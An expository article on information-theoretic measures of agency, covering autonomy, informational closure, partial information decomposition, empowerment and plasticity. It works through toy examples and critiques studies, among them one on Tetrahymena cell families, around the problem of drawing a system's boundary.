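# Information-theoretic measures of agency and the problem of where to draw the agent's boundary

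## What has to be fixed before agency can be measured?

Information-theoretic measures of agency are numerical scores for how far some part of the world behaves as an agent. Researchers compute them from probabilities. For example, a measure may score how well a thing's present state predicts its next one, or how much its survival depends on what it has registered about its surroundings. Much of the work comes from artificial life, which studies life in general through simulations, robots and synthetic chemistry. Theoretical biologists and neuroscientists have also contributed.

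Such a score is attractive because it does not depend on what a thing is made of. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to an exoplanet who know almost nothing about the local life but want a procedure for picking out individuals. The local life may have no cell walls to look for, but patterns of prediction could still reveal it. Before the visitors can apply a formula, though, they need a model of the planet, and building one requires several decisions.

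### Variables, rules and a starting distribution

The model is a *causal system*, a set of variables with rules for how each variable's next state depends on the present states. A very small one, called the three-unit example here, has three bits, a, b and c. At each step, a and b swap values and c keeps its own, so the rules are a' = b, b' = a and c' = c, where a prime marks the value one step later.

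A causal system can be drawn as a series of columns, one for each moment, with one dot per variable in each column and an arrow from each dot to whatever it influences in the next column. In the three-unit example, the arrows from a and b cross, and the arrow from c runs straight. Every arrow points forward in time, so the drawing has no loops even though a and b keep influencing each other. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) uses loop-free graphs like this and gives each dot a mechanism, a table of probabilities for its state given the states of the dots that have arrows into it. A strict rule like a' = b is the case where all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

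The rules leave open how often a equals 1. For that the modeller has to add a starting distribution, a probability for each initial combination of states. Rules and starting distribution together give a stochastic process, that is, a probability for every possible history. For a system with states s and an environment with states e, Krakauer and colleagues write the probability of a two-step history as

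P(s₁, e₁, s₂, e₂) = μ(s₁, e₁) · φ(e₁, s₁; s₂) · ψ(s₁, e₁; e₂)

where μ is the starting distribution, φ the rule for the system's next state and ψ the rule for the environment's. Longer histories just multiply in more φs and ψs.

In the standard start for the three-unit example, a separate fair coin toss sets each unit, so each of the eight combinations has probability 1/8. If a single toss sets both a and b instead, the rules stay the same, but a and b always match, and anyone who gathers statistics will get different numbers.

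### Entropy and its relatives

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a two-headed coin has none, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If the result of one fair coin toss is written on two slips of paper, the slips share 1 bit, while the results of two separate tosses share none. Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so on its own it cannot show which variable drives the other.

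*Conditional mutual information*, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z. Conditioning can reduce it. If you saw the toss, reading one slip teaches you nothing about the other. Conditioning can also increase it. If X and Y are tosses of two fair coins and Z records only whether they match, X and Y share 0 bits, but given Z either toss determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

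The *chain rule* splits the information that two sources jointly provide about a third variable: I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X). With the matching coins, X alone provides 0 bits about Z and Y adds 1 bit once X is known, for a total of 1. The modeller can take the sources in either order, but the order changes how much information each is credited with. If X and Y are the two slips and Z is the toss, whichever slip comes first is credited with the whole bit and the other with none. Anyone dividing the information about a system's next state between the system and its surroundings faces the same problem.

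### Observing and intervening

In the three-unit example where a and b are copies of one toss, a predicts a' perfectly, so an observer would measure one bit of mutual information between them. But a' takes its value from b, so forcing a to 1 does not change a'.

Forcing a value like this is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing the value it takes. In Ay and Polani's formalism, intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving all the other mechanisms alone. One of their examples shows that observation can also miss a cause. A coin W feeds two copies, X and Y, and a fourth variable Z equals 1 if the copies differ. They never differ, so Z is always 0 and observation can't reveal its connection with W. But if we intervene to fix Y, X still follows W while Y does not. W then determines Z, and the information flow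 from W to Z is 1 bit.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) turns the idea into an experimental procedure. The experimenter uses a fair coin toss to decide whether to flip one chosen cell, and measures the mutual information between the toss and some later state. The toss is independent of everything else in the set-up, so any information about it in the later state must have come through the flip. In a deterministic system with a fixed starting state, a single two-valued cell scores exactly 1 bit if the flip changes its later value and 0 if it does not.

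In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) computed the observed and interventional versions of one autonomy measure for 97 small artificial neural networks that had evolved in simulation to follow a path. The two versions correlated at 0.70. Among networks evolved for the same task, the observed version hardly varied while the interventional one varied a good deal, so a researcher comparing individual networks could reach quite different conclusions depending on which version they used.

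When using interventions, the modeller must choose whether to force each state equally often or as often as the system visits it when left alone. Outside a simulation, someone must also determine which actions in the world correspond to which interventions in the model, as Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* For example, a drug that silences one neuron may also affect its neighbours, so giving the drug may not correspond to setting only that neuron's variable in the model.

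### What "agency" is supposed to mean

Researchers use the vocabulary of agency loosely. In *Hybrid Life*, Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) give the informal definition of agents as autonomous systems that act on their environment to fulfil their goals, and complain that researchers have often taken these notions for granted. "Autonomy" usually means that a system determines its own states or actions, and "individuality" that it is a unified thing distinct from its surroundings, but the two terms are not always kept separate. Krakauer and colleagues define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future, and their score for "organismal individuality" is a quantity that earlier work had called autonomy. Albantakis distinguishes self-determination (how much a system fixes its own internal states), closure (whether it forms an entity independent of the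 environment) and agency (whether its actions come from its own mechanisms).

The most useful yardstick comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*. They require an agent to meet three conditions together. *Individuality*: the system must define its own identity and so mark itself off from its surroundings. *Interactional asymmetry*: it must be an active source of what passes between it and the environment. *Normativity*: it must regulate that activity by goals or norms that are its own, so that it can fail by its own standard. Planets cannot fail to obey gravity. Their test cases show how the conditions come apart:

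| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm met or followed? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by its own metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

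Information measures bear mostly on the second condition. They measure how much of what a system does next comes from the system and how much comes from outside. In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed an early measure of this kind: the mutual information between a system's successive states, given the history of the environment.

Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that statistics can settle even this much. Someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives from it go through nearly the same physics, apart from a split second at the edge, and a measure averaged over the whole descent would probably miss the difference. They want to capture modulation, in which the agent changes the conditions of its own coupling with the environment. System and environment act on each other symmetrically, dS/dt = F_Q(S,E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S,E), where Q stands for the conditions that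 shape the coupling. For some interval T, though, the agent itself changes a few of those conditions, p, according to Δp = H_T(S). The diver does this by pushing off, which changes the coupling from standing on rock to free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues grant that a large sample of nearly identical cases would help, so their objection has less force in a simulation, where the modeller can rerun the split second at the edge as often as the statistics require.

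These measures mostly leave out normativity. Bit c in the three-unit example predicts itself perfectly but has no goals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert come closest to including normativity in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), where they count only the information about the environment that a system needs to keep existing. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) requires only that the agent store information and later use it in dealing with its environment, which is openly a weaker norm than the one in *Defining Agency*.

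Individuality is the most troublesome of the three conditions for agency. Many information measures score how well a candidate system holds together or persists, but individuality requires the system to mark *itself* off from its environment, because a boundary drawn by an observer already presupposes another agent. Barandiaran and colleagues note that an observer can separate system from environment in any way, and that the problem is to justify one particular separation. Later work often avoids this problem. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) restates all three conditions, then sets the boundary aside to concentrate on how a system initiates an action.

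### The choices already made

By the time anyone computes a score, then, the modeller has settled at least the following.

1. The variables. They might be chemical concentrations, counts of cell types or the on-off states of simulated neurons. Whatever the modeller leaves out cannot be part of an agent.

2. Their grain. *Coarse-graining* replaces detailed variables by fewer variables that lump their states together. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, gives the homely case of rounding measurements of bat wings to the nearest centimetre. It can change the verdict: in *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), the same simulated creature scores higher on integrated information, a measure of how far a whole constrains itself beyond what its parts do, at a coarse grain than at a fine one.

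3. The time step. With three separate tosses, a tells nothing about a', because a' copies b. Look only at every second tick, and the two swaps cancel. Now a predicts its own next recorded value perfectly.

4. The starting distribution, or, for measures based on observation, the circumstances in which the system runs. Albantakis points out that scores computed from observed activity depend on the task environment and so are not intrinsic to the agent.

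5. Which variables form the system.

The fifth choice is a *partition*, a division of the variables into non-overlapping groups. Usually there are two: the system, S, which holds the candidate agent's variables, and the environment, E, which holds all the rest. S' and E' are their states one step later. Each of n variables can go on either side, which makes 2^n divisions, and dropping the two that leave one side empty gives Bourrat's count of 2^n − 2. The three-unit example has six: the system can be a, b, c, or any pair of them. Ten variables allow 1,022 partitions and twenty allow 1,048,574. (Taking a as the system with b and c as environment counts separately from the reverse, since the two name different candidate agents.)

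In most studies the modeller picks one of these beforehand, which is called a *given partition*. LuValle and colleagues say openly that the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon are all part of the experimental specification. In one run that they plot, the candidate agent is ten adjacent cells that the experimenters chose from a longer row. The abstract of *Autonomy* refers to the "seemingly innocent" distinction between system and environment that its measure took for granted. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated agents, calls for a stricter definition of an agent because modellers cannot always draw its borders in advance.

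Any model requires some of these decisions. An astronomer predicting eclipses also chooses variables and a time step, and nobody thinks this makes the eclipses less real. Choosing S seems more suspect, because the measure was supposed to find S. But the grain and the time step can also change the score. Which of these choices may a definition of agency take for granted?

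## How can information theory measure autonomy?

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost assumed a given partition and worked out what they could measure with it. Their 2006 paper on closure and 2008 paper on autonomy together supply most of the quantities that Krakauer and colleagues later turned into measures of individuality.

Closure is an old idea in systems theory. Loosely, as *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains it, a system is closed if someone can describe it without referring to the environment it is part of. The 2006 paper, *Information and Closure in Systems Theory*, put this into bits. Suppose you already know the system's present state. Learning the environment's present state may still improve your prediction of what the system does next, and the size of the improvement is the *environmental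 dependence*:

nC = I(S';E|S)

A system with nC = 0 is *informationally closed*.

Closure can come cheaply. Bit c in the three-unit example is closed, but only because nothing outside has any bearing on it. A migratory bird with a good internal calendar is more interesting. Day length predicts when the bird will leave, so the environment does carry information about its future, but if the calendar is accurate then day length adds nothing for someone who can already read the calendar. Bertschinger and colleagues called this kind of closure non-trivial, and their score for it, *non-trivial informational closure* or NTIC, is the environment's information about the system's next state minus the part that the system's own state does not already supply:

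NTIC = I(S';E) − I(S';E|S)

The hope was that non-trivial informational closure would capture what it means for a system to model its surroundings. According to *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020), this notion of modelling was attractive because it needs no explicit representations inside the system and makes no assumptions about the system's internal structure.

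### When to count the environment

The 2008 paper *Autonomy* shifted the focus from closure to control. An obvious way to measure control is *self-prediction*, A* = I(S';S), or how much information the system's present state carries about its next one. Krakauer and colleagues trace the use of this quantity as a measure of autonomy to a 2006 paper on viruses by Krakauer and Zanotto.

The problem with A* is that it can be high for a system whose behavior is set entirely by its environment, such as a weathervane. The vane's current direction is a good guide to its direction a minute from now, because the wind that turns it is usually steady. Conditioning on the wind removes its contribution. Once you know what the wind has been doing, the vane's earlier direction adds no information, so the *conditional self-prediction*, A = I(S';S|E), is zero. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend conditioning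 when the system cannot influence its environment at all, because any correlation between the two must then come from the environment or a common cause, and none of it should be attributed to the system.

In another example, the system is a light switch and the environment is the lamp it controls. The switch stays put for hours, so its position predicts its later position. Conditioning on the lamp removes nearly all of this prediction from the score, because the lamp already shows where the switch is. A is close to zero again, but this time the lamp matches the switch because the switch controls it. Conditioning therefore attributes the switch's own persistence to the lamp. Bertschinger and colleagues drop the conditioning and use A* when the system has full control over its environment.

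Most systems that people call agents fall between the vane and the switch, because they both affect their surroundings and are affected by them. *Autonomy* acknowledges that in these cases it is unclear whether the system or its surroundings caused the correlations.

The 2008 measure also conditions on the environment's history, where the formula for A above uses only its present state. Albantakis writes the general version with m past states of the environment:

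Aₘ = H(Sₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

The choice of m can decide the result. Suppose a system has two slots. At each step, the first copies a fresh coin toss from the environment, and the second copies what the first held before. With m = 1, the system scores 1 bit of autonomy, because the value about to move into the second slot can't be predicted from the latest toss. With m = 2, it scores 0, because that value is the toss before. A long enough history therefore removes from the score everything the system remembers about its environment. Whether it should is debatable, because a creature that acts on what it saw yesterday looks more autonomous than one that can only react. Albantakis raises the question of whether such memory should count. Bertschinger's 2009 research summary, also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

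In a deterministic system the second term of the formula is zero, because the system's state and inputs determine its next state. Autonomy then equals the uncertainty about the system that remains for someone who has watched only the environment.

*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) soon afterwards adapted the measure to continuous data, using regression in place of information. A variable has high "G-autonomy" if adding its own past to the past of external variables improves a forecast of its future. This is again the weathervane test, and it has the same problem with the light switch.

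### Two ways to divide the same information

A* and A are closely related. Both come from the total information that system and environment together provide about the system's next state, I(S';S,E). By the chain rule, the modeller can count the system first and then whatever the environment adds:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S) = A* + nC

or count the environment first and then whatever the system adds:

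I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E) = I(S';E) + A

The total is the same either way, so

A* + nC = A + I(S';E)

Move A to the left and nC to the right, and both sides equal NTIC:

NTIC = A* − A = I(S';E) − nC

NTIC can therefore be read in two ways. It was introduced as a measure of how much of the environment's information about the system's next state is already contained in the system's current state. It is also the difference between the two autonomy scores, which is how much the result changes when a modeller conditions on the environment. For the weathervane and the light switch, almost the whole score depends on that choice.

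Four tiny worlds show the range. Each has a one-bit system and a one-bit environment.

| World | A* | I(S';E) | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps its own bit; the environment is a fresh coin toss each time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The system copies a fresh coin toss from the environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| System and environment hold the same lasting bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
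| The system's next bit says whether its present bit differs from a fresh toss in the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last world, as with the matching coins, neither source predicts anything without the other. A attributes the whole bit to the system, and nC attributes the same bit to the environment, so the two add up to 2 bits when there was only 1. This is why NTIC can be negative.

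It is also a problem for the 2008 recipe. The environment here is a coin toss that the system cannot influence, so under the recipe the right measure is A, which equals 1. But the system's current state determines its next state only in combination with the toss. In the abstract of a working-paper version, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues wrote that the conditioned measure works well when the system cannot influence the environment. The published abstract adds the condition that the environment must not interact "synergetically" with the system.

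### Unique, shared and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, separates the kinds of information that A* and A mix. It divides the total into four parts, and each of the four worlds contains only one of them. In the first world the information is *unique* to the system. In the second it is unique to the environment. In the third it is *shared*, meaning that either source alone provides it. In the fourth it is *synergistic* (Krakauer and colleagues say "complementary"), meaning that it is available only from both sources together.

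Real systems have a mixture, and the earlier quantities are sums:

- A* = shared + unique to the system
- I(S';E) = shared + unique to the environment
- A = synergistic + unique to the system
- nC = synergistic + unique to the environment

Subtracting the third line from the first shows that NTIC equals shared information minus synergistic information. A score of zero can mean that a system has neither, or that it has large but equal amounts of both.

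One of these four equations follows from the others by the identity above, leaving three equations for four unknowns. The probabilities alone therefore do not determine the four parts. Researchers have to define one part separately, after which the other three follow, but they have not agreed on which definition to use.

A simple proposal sets shared information equal to the smaller of A* and I(S';E). This is easy to compute, but it compares only the amounts of information, not their content. Suppose a system keeps two bits of its own and fills a third slot with a fresh coin toss from the environment at every step. The system's present state provides 2 bits about its next state and the environment provides 1, so this definition counts 1 bit as shared, and the arithmetic then requires 1 bit of synergy as well. But the two sources provide information about different slots, so nothing overlaps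 and nothing needs combining. A definition that accounted for this would assign 2 bits uniquely to the system, 1 bit uniquely to the environment, and zero to both shared information and synergy.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, used projections in the space of probability distributions to build a rival definition of shared information. They stress that shared information in this sense differs from mutual information. It is the information that two sources both provide about a third variable, whether or not the sources resemble each other. By 2018 there were enough proposals to warrant a special issue of the journal *Entropy*, *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions*. Bertschinger and Jost co-wrote its opening survey.

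Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and sidestep it. They use the four parts to interpret their scores, while the scores themselves, A*, A and nC, need only ordinary mutual information. Each score becomes a form of individuality:

- *Organismal individuality* is A*. A well-adapted organism shares a good deal of information with its surroundings, through evolution or learning, and holds more that is private.
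- *Colonial individuality* is A. Krakauer and colleagues have microbes in mind, which share little with their environment in advance and regulate themselves through constant interaction with it.
- *Environmentally determined individuality* is nC. Their example is a vortex that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid.

They call NTIC "environmental coding" and interpret it as nature against nurture, comparing how much information about the environment is built into a system with how much the system must obtain through continuing interaction.

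Every system gets a score on all three forms, so the forms don't sort systems into separate classes. A system that only preserves its own bit gets the maximum score as both an organism and a colony. Krakauer and colleagues also write that a system with minimal nC is insensitive to its environment and so neither organismal nor colonial. This does not fit their own definitions, since the system that preserves its bit has nC = 0. The biological names are best read as suggestions about where each kind of information might occur.

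In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues set out to infer individuals from data rather than assume that they exist. The published version defines scores only for a partition that someone has already chosen. It sketches how one might enlarge a candidate system to find its boundary, but leaves the algorithm for future work.

### Two bits that hide who is in control

Even when the boundary between system and environment is fixed, these scores cannot always distinguish a system that controls its environment from one that follows it. For example, suppose the system and the environment are one bit each, set initially by independent fair coin tosses, and can follow either of two rules.

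Rule 1: both next states copy the environment, so S' = E and E' = E.

Rule 2: both next states copy the system, so S' = S and E' = S.

The system is a perfect follower under Rule 1, like the weathervane, and a perfect controller under Rule 2. Under either rule, the two bits match after one step and never change again. Half of all runs settle at 0 and 0, and the other half at 1 and 1.

From then on both rules produce the third world in the table. The system's bit predicts its next state perfectly, so A* = 1. The environment's bit predicts that state just as well, so neither bit adds information to the other's prediction (A = 0 and nC = 0), and NTIC is 1. Partial information decomposition does not distinguish the two rules either. Under any definition that keeps all four parts nonnegative, A = 0 and nC = 0 force both unique parts and the synergy to zero, so the whole bit is shared.

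The 2008 recipe gives sensible answers. Under Rule 1 the system cannot affect its environment, so the right measure is A, which is 0. Under Rule 2 it has full control, so the right measure is A*, which is 1. But the modeller must already know the rule to choose between the measures, because the statistics are identical under both rules. *Autonomy* calls this the attribution of control, meaning the responsibility for observed effects.

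An intervention can distinguish the two rules. Suppose the system's bit is forced to 0 when both bits are 1. Under Rule 1, the environment still holds 1, and the system returns to 1 one step later. Under Rule 2, both bits become 0 and stay there. Bertschinger and colleagues defined a "causal" version of their measure for cases where the modeller knows how the parts interact. Albantakis describes a corresponding version of A*, calculated by forcing the system into its various states as often as it would normally visit them. Its value is 0 under Rule 1 and 1 under Rule 2. The causal approach still cannot resolve cases of synergy, a limitation acknowledged in the 2008 abstract, because when a result requires both the system and the environment, there is no fact about which of them produced it alone.

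The example depends on the two bits never flipping by accident. If each occasionally did, someone who watched for long enough could tell the two rules apart without intervening. Under Rule 1, accidental flips in the system would disappear while those in the environment would spread, and under Rule 2 the reverse would happen. This ambiguity is greatest when the system and environment track each other most closely, which is also when NTIC is highest.

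That matters for anyone who reads more into high NTIC. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) equates a process's level of consciousness with its degree of NTIC, and it includes a section on why informational closure does not imply causality. The two bits show this clearly, since the bit that only copies the other gets the same score as the bit it copies.

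### From gliders to living cells

Bertschinger and colleagues evaluated their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and a "tessellation automaton". The last two are difficult cases for a measure that takes the partition as given. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across it, so the cells that make up the glider keep changing. The tessellation automaton, which Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974, simulates *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A catalyst turns loose particles into links, which join into a membrane around the catalyst. The system builds its own boundary as it runs, but whoever computes the score must still specify which parts of the grid belong to S.

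The simulation in Krakauer and colleagues is simpler and shows more clearly how the scores behave. It has two units, a system s and an environment e, each either +1 or −1. The probability that the system's next state is +1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(δ + αs + βe + γse)))

where δ is a constant bias, α is the strength of the system's memory, β is the pull of the environment, and γ is the strength of an effect that depends on both at once. The environment has its own copy of the formula. Krakauer and colleagues vary the system's α, β and γ in two settings, one where the environment is random and one where it has memory of its own (its α is 2). In neither does the system influence the environment.

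When γ is zero and the environment is random, A* and A are hard to tell apart, and both grow with the system's memory. As γ rises, A* becomes small unless the system's memory is strong, while A is highest where memory and direct pull are both weak, because most of the information now lies in the combination of the two units. At high γ, A and nC become almost indistinguishable, for the same reason that both equal 1 in the fourth world of the table.

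Giving the environment a memory has the most revealing effect. At strong β and low γ, A* is then high while A and nC are low. Krakauer and colleagues take this to mean that the system can adapt to its environment, and that information which used to flow in from outside has become internal to it. But suppose the system has no memory and simply follows the environment, like a slightly unreliable weathervane, with β = 2 and everything else at zero. In the random environment, A* is 0 and nC is 0.87 bits. In the environment with memory, A* rises to 0.70 and nC falls to 0.17, even though the system's rule is the same and only the environment has become steadier. A is 0 in both environments, which is the answer the 2008 recipe would give, since the system has no influence on its surroundings.

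The most detailed recent application is to living cells. In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) filmed *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled swimmer covered in tiny beating hairs, in flat round chambers 800 micrometres across. Each recording followed one founder cell until it had divided into eight, giving a family of 15 cells over four generations. Seven families gave 105 cells in total. The camera took ten frames a second, for about 14 hours of observation.

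For each cell, the system was a single variable, its kinetic energy, which the researchers computed as half the square of its speed. The environment was the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber. They estimated NTIC for every cell in the early, middle and last phases of its life, then shuffled the siblings' data 50 times to estimate the scores expected by chance. They classed a cell as "coupled" if its energy was significantly correlated with its siblings' and its NTIC was above chance, "information-closed" if its energy was correlated but its NTIC was not above chance, and "independent" if there was no significant correlation.

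| Phase | Coupled | "Information-closed" | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| Last | 75% | 13% | 10% |

The few remaining cells fitted none of these groups. Ikegami and colleagues conclude that the community comes first and individuals emerge from it. In their account, a newborn cell moves with the collective, becomes temporarily autonomous in mid-life, and couples with the collective again as it prepares to divide.

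Ikegami and colleagues use "information closure" to mean NTIC near zero, whereas in 2006 it meant nC = 0, and a system can meet either condition without meeting the other. They are aware of the difference and reject the older condition, arguing that an agent should receive information from its surroundings without losing its capacity for self-prediction. In their "closed" cells, the siblings still add something to the prediction, so those cells are open by the 2006 definition.

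The meaning of a positive NTIC also shifts within the paper. The introduction uses it to identify "self-sustaining individuals", but the conclusion attributes it to cells whose future the community determines. The two-bit example allows both readings, which may explain the inconsistency.

The effects are also small. In the middle phase, a cell's own energy provided on average 0.94 bits about its next value, and its siblings' energy provided 0.05. Mean NTIC was about 0.03 bits, which by the identity leaves roughly 0.02 for nC. By any of these measures, nearly all the predictable change in a cell's energy comes from the cell itself, and the three groups differ by a few hundredths of a bit. A cell counts as "closed" when a test fails to find NTIC above chance, which is weaker evidence than finding that NTIC is zero. The researchers report that middle-phase NTIC stays close to zero when they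 average the data over longer blocks of time, but their own figures rise from 0.03 to 0.12 with blocks of ten frames. Without averaging, NTIC was also 0.12 in the last phase, when three quarters of the cells counted as coupled.

The pattern across phases could also come from shared timing. *Tetrahymena* cells divide in synchrony, and they swim slowly just after one division and just before the next. Cells that slow down and speed up on the same schedule will look coupled at the beginning and end of their lives even if they do not interact. Shuffling the siblings' data does not rule this out, because it destroys the shared schedule along with any effect of interaction. Ikegami and colleagues exclude these two phases as confounded when they study inheritance, but the percentages above include them.

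The inheritance result uses only the middle phase and is somewhat more reliable. "Closed" cells differed more from their parents in how their kinetic energy was distributed than coupled cells did (mean divergence 0.276 against 0.173). This difference had a p-value of 0.041 after correction. The overall test across all three groups gave p = 0.051, which the paper calls significant, although it is just above the usual limit of 0.05.

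The dispute over partial information decomposition has practical consequences here. Ikegami and colleagues argue that their "closed" cells must contain real synergy, so that the collective helps make the cell's future predictable. Their argument sets shared information equal to the smaller of the two sources' contributions, but they maintain that the conclusion would hold under another definition as long as a cell's own state predicts its future better than its siblings' states do. The system with two bits of its own and one borrowed toss is a counterexample. Its state predicts its future better than the environment does and its NTIC is 0, yet it has no synergy under a definition based on content.

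An experiment that removed a sibling or disturbed one cell, to see whether the others behaved differently, would help most. The study included no such experiment, so its claim that the community generates its individuals rests on correlations that a shared clock could also produce. The analysis also treated each cell as a separate system from the start, using outlines supplied by the tracking software. It did not compare a single cell with a pair of sisters, or with all eight cells together, as candidates for the individual.

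## How do measures based on action and survival define an agent?

A system can get the highest possible score for self-prediction without doing anything, as bit c does in the three-unit example by never changing its value. Some researchers therefore look beyond prediction and ask how far a system can change what happens to it, or whether it would fall apart without the information it has.

### Empowerment

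In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a goal that would suit any creature in any habitat. They noted that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money gives people more choice of what to do, and Othello players try to have many moves available. They advised an agent with no more specific aim to keep its options open, and *empowerment* measures how many options it has.

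The measure treats the world as a communication line from the agent back to itself. The agent sends a message by acting, and it receives whatever its sensor shows some steps later. Write U₁, …, Uₙ for n successive actions and Y for the sensor reading that follows them. Then

empowerment = max I(U₁, …, Uₙ; Y)

where the maximum is over every probability distribution the agent might use to pick its actions. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel, the most information that anyone could get through it. Empowerment therefore concerns what an agent could do, and an agent that sits still all day has as much of it as one in the same spot that is about to roam. It is also a causal quantity, because the calculation sets the actions freely and does not rely on the ones that happen to occur.

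On an endless square grid, suppose an agent can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put, and its sensor shows which cell it is in. One step can bring it to any of five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. Two steps reach 13 cells (3.70 bits) and five steps reach 61 (5.93 bits). Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and computed five-step empowerment, in bits, for agents starting in different cells:

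| Sensor shows | Box that cannot move | Box that the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| Agent's and box's positions | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent near it can reach slightly fewer cells. A pushable box adds possibilities, because the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places, but only an agent that can see the box benefits. The two entries in the right-hand column describe the same grid, box and five actions with different sensors, and the sensor makes a difference of up to 1.86 bits close to the box.

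Empowerment gives sensible answers in cases where A* and A fail. If the light switch is the actuator and the lamp is what is sensed, empowerment is 1 bit, because the switch controls the lamp. It is 0 if the weathervane is the actuator and the wind is what is sensed, because turning the vane doesn't change the wind's direction. But people don't consider a light switch an agent, so nonzero empowerment can't be enough to make something an agent.

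Klyubin and colleagues regard "the environment" as a by-product of the way sensors and actuators interact, and they define empowerment using only the sensors and actuators. This requires less than a full partition into system and environment, because everything else goes into one group that need not be divided into body and world. Someone still has to choose the actuator and the sensor, though, and the result depends on that choice. In the three-unit example, with a as actuator and b as sensor, one-step empowerment is 1 bit, since b' = a. With a as actuator and c as sensor, it is 0. The formula can be applied to either choice and gives no reason to think that any of these bits really is an actuator or a sensor.

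### Plasticity, and a definition that applies to both sides

A machine that ignores everything it senses can still have high empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) adds *plasticity*, which measures influence in the other direction, from an agent's observations to its later actions. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed script has no plasticity.

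Both quantities rest on *directed information*, which Massey introduced in 1990. At each step it takes what one sequence so far reveals about the next item of another sequence, beyond what the second sequence's own past reveals, and it adds these amounts up:

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, maximised over the agents under consideration. Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions, maximised over environments. Abel and colleagues extend the formula for directed information so that the two sequences can start and stop at different times, which lets them measure plasticity during any stretch of an agent's life.

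"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" starts from an *interface*, a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, each with at least two members. An agent is any rule that turns the history of the exchange so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any rule that turns that history into probabilities for the next observation. The two definitions are the same except that actions and observations are swapped, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

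Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot reach the maximum of both over the same stretch of time, because the size of the interface caps their sum. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. A coin toss controls the light in the first room, the lever controls it in the last, and the rooms between mix the two. The mouse has the most to learn from the light in the first room and the most power over it in the last.

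Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. But by their mirror result, this can never be true of only one side. Suppose the mouse is in one of the middle rooms, where it both affects the light and reacts to it. Then the light also affects the mouse and reacts to it, so the room has both plasticity and empowerment and must be an agent too. This is acceptable in poker, where the environment is another agent, Bob, but for the mouse it loses the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues required of an agent. Abel and colleagues leave a full conceptual analysis to later work, but any repair would need something to tell the two sides apart, and an interface contains nothing that does so.

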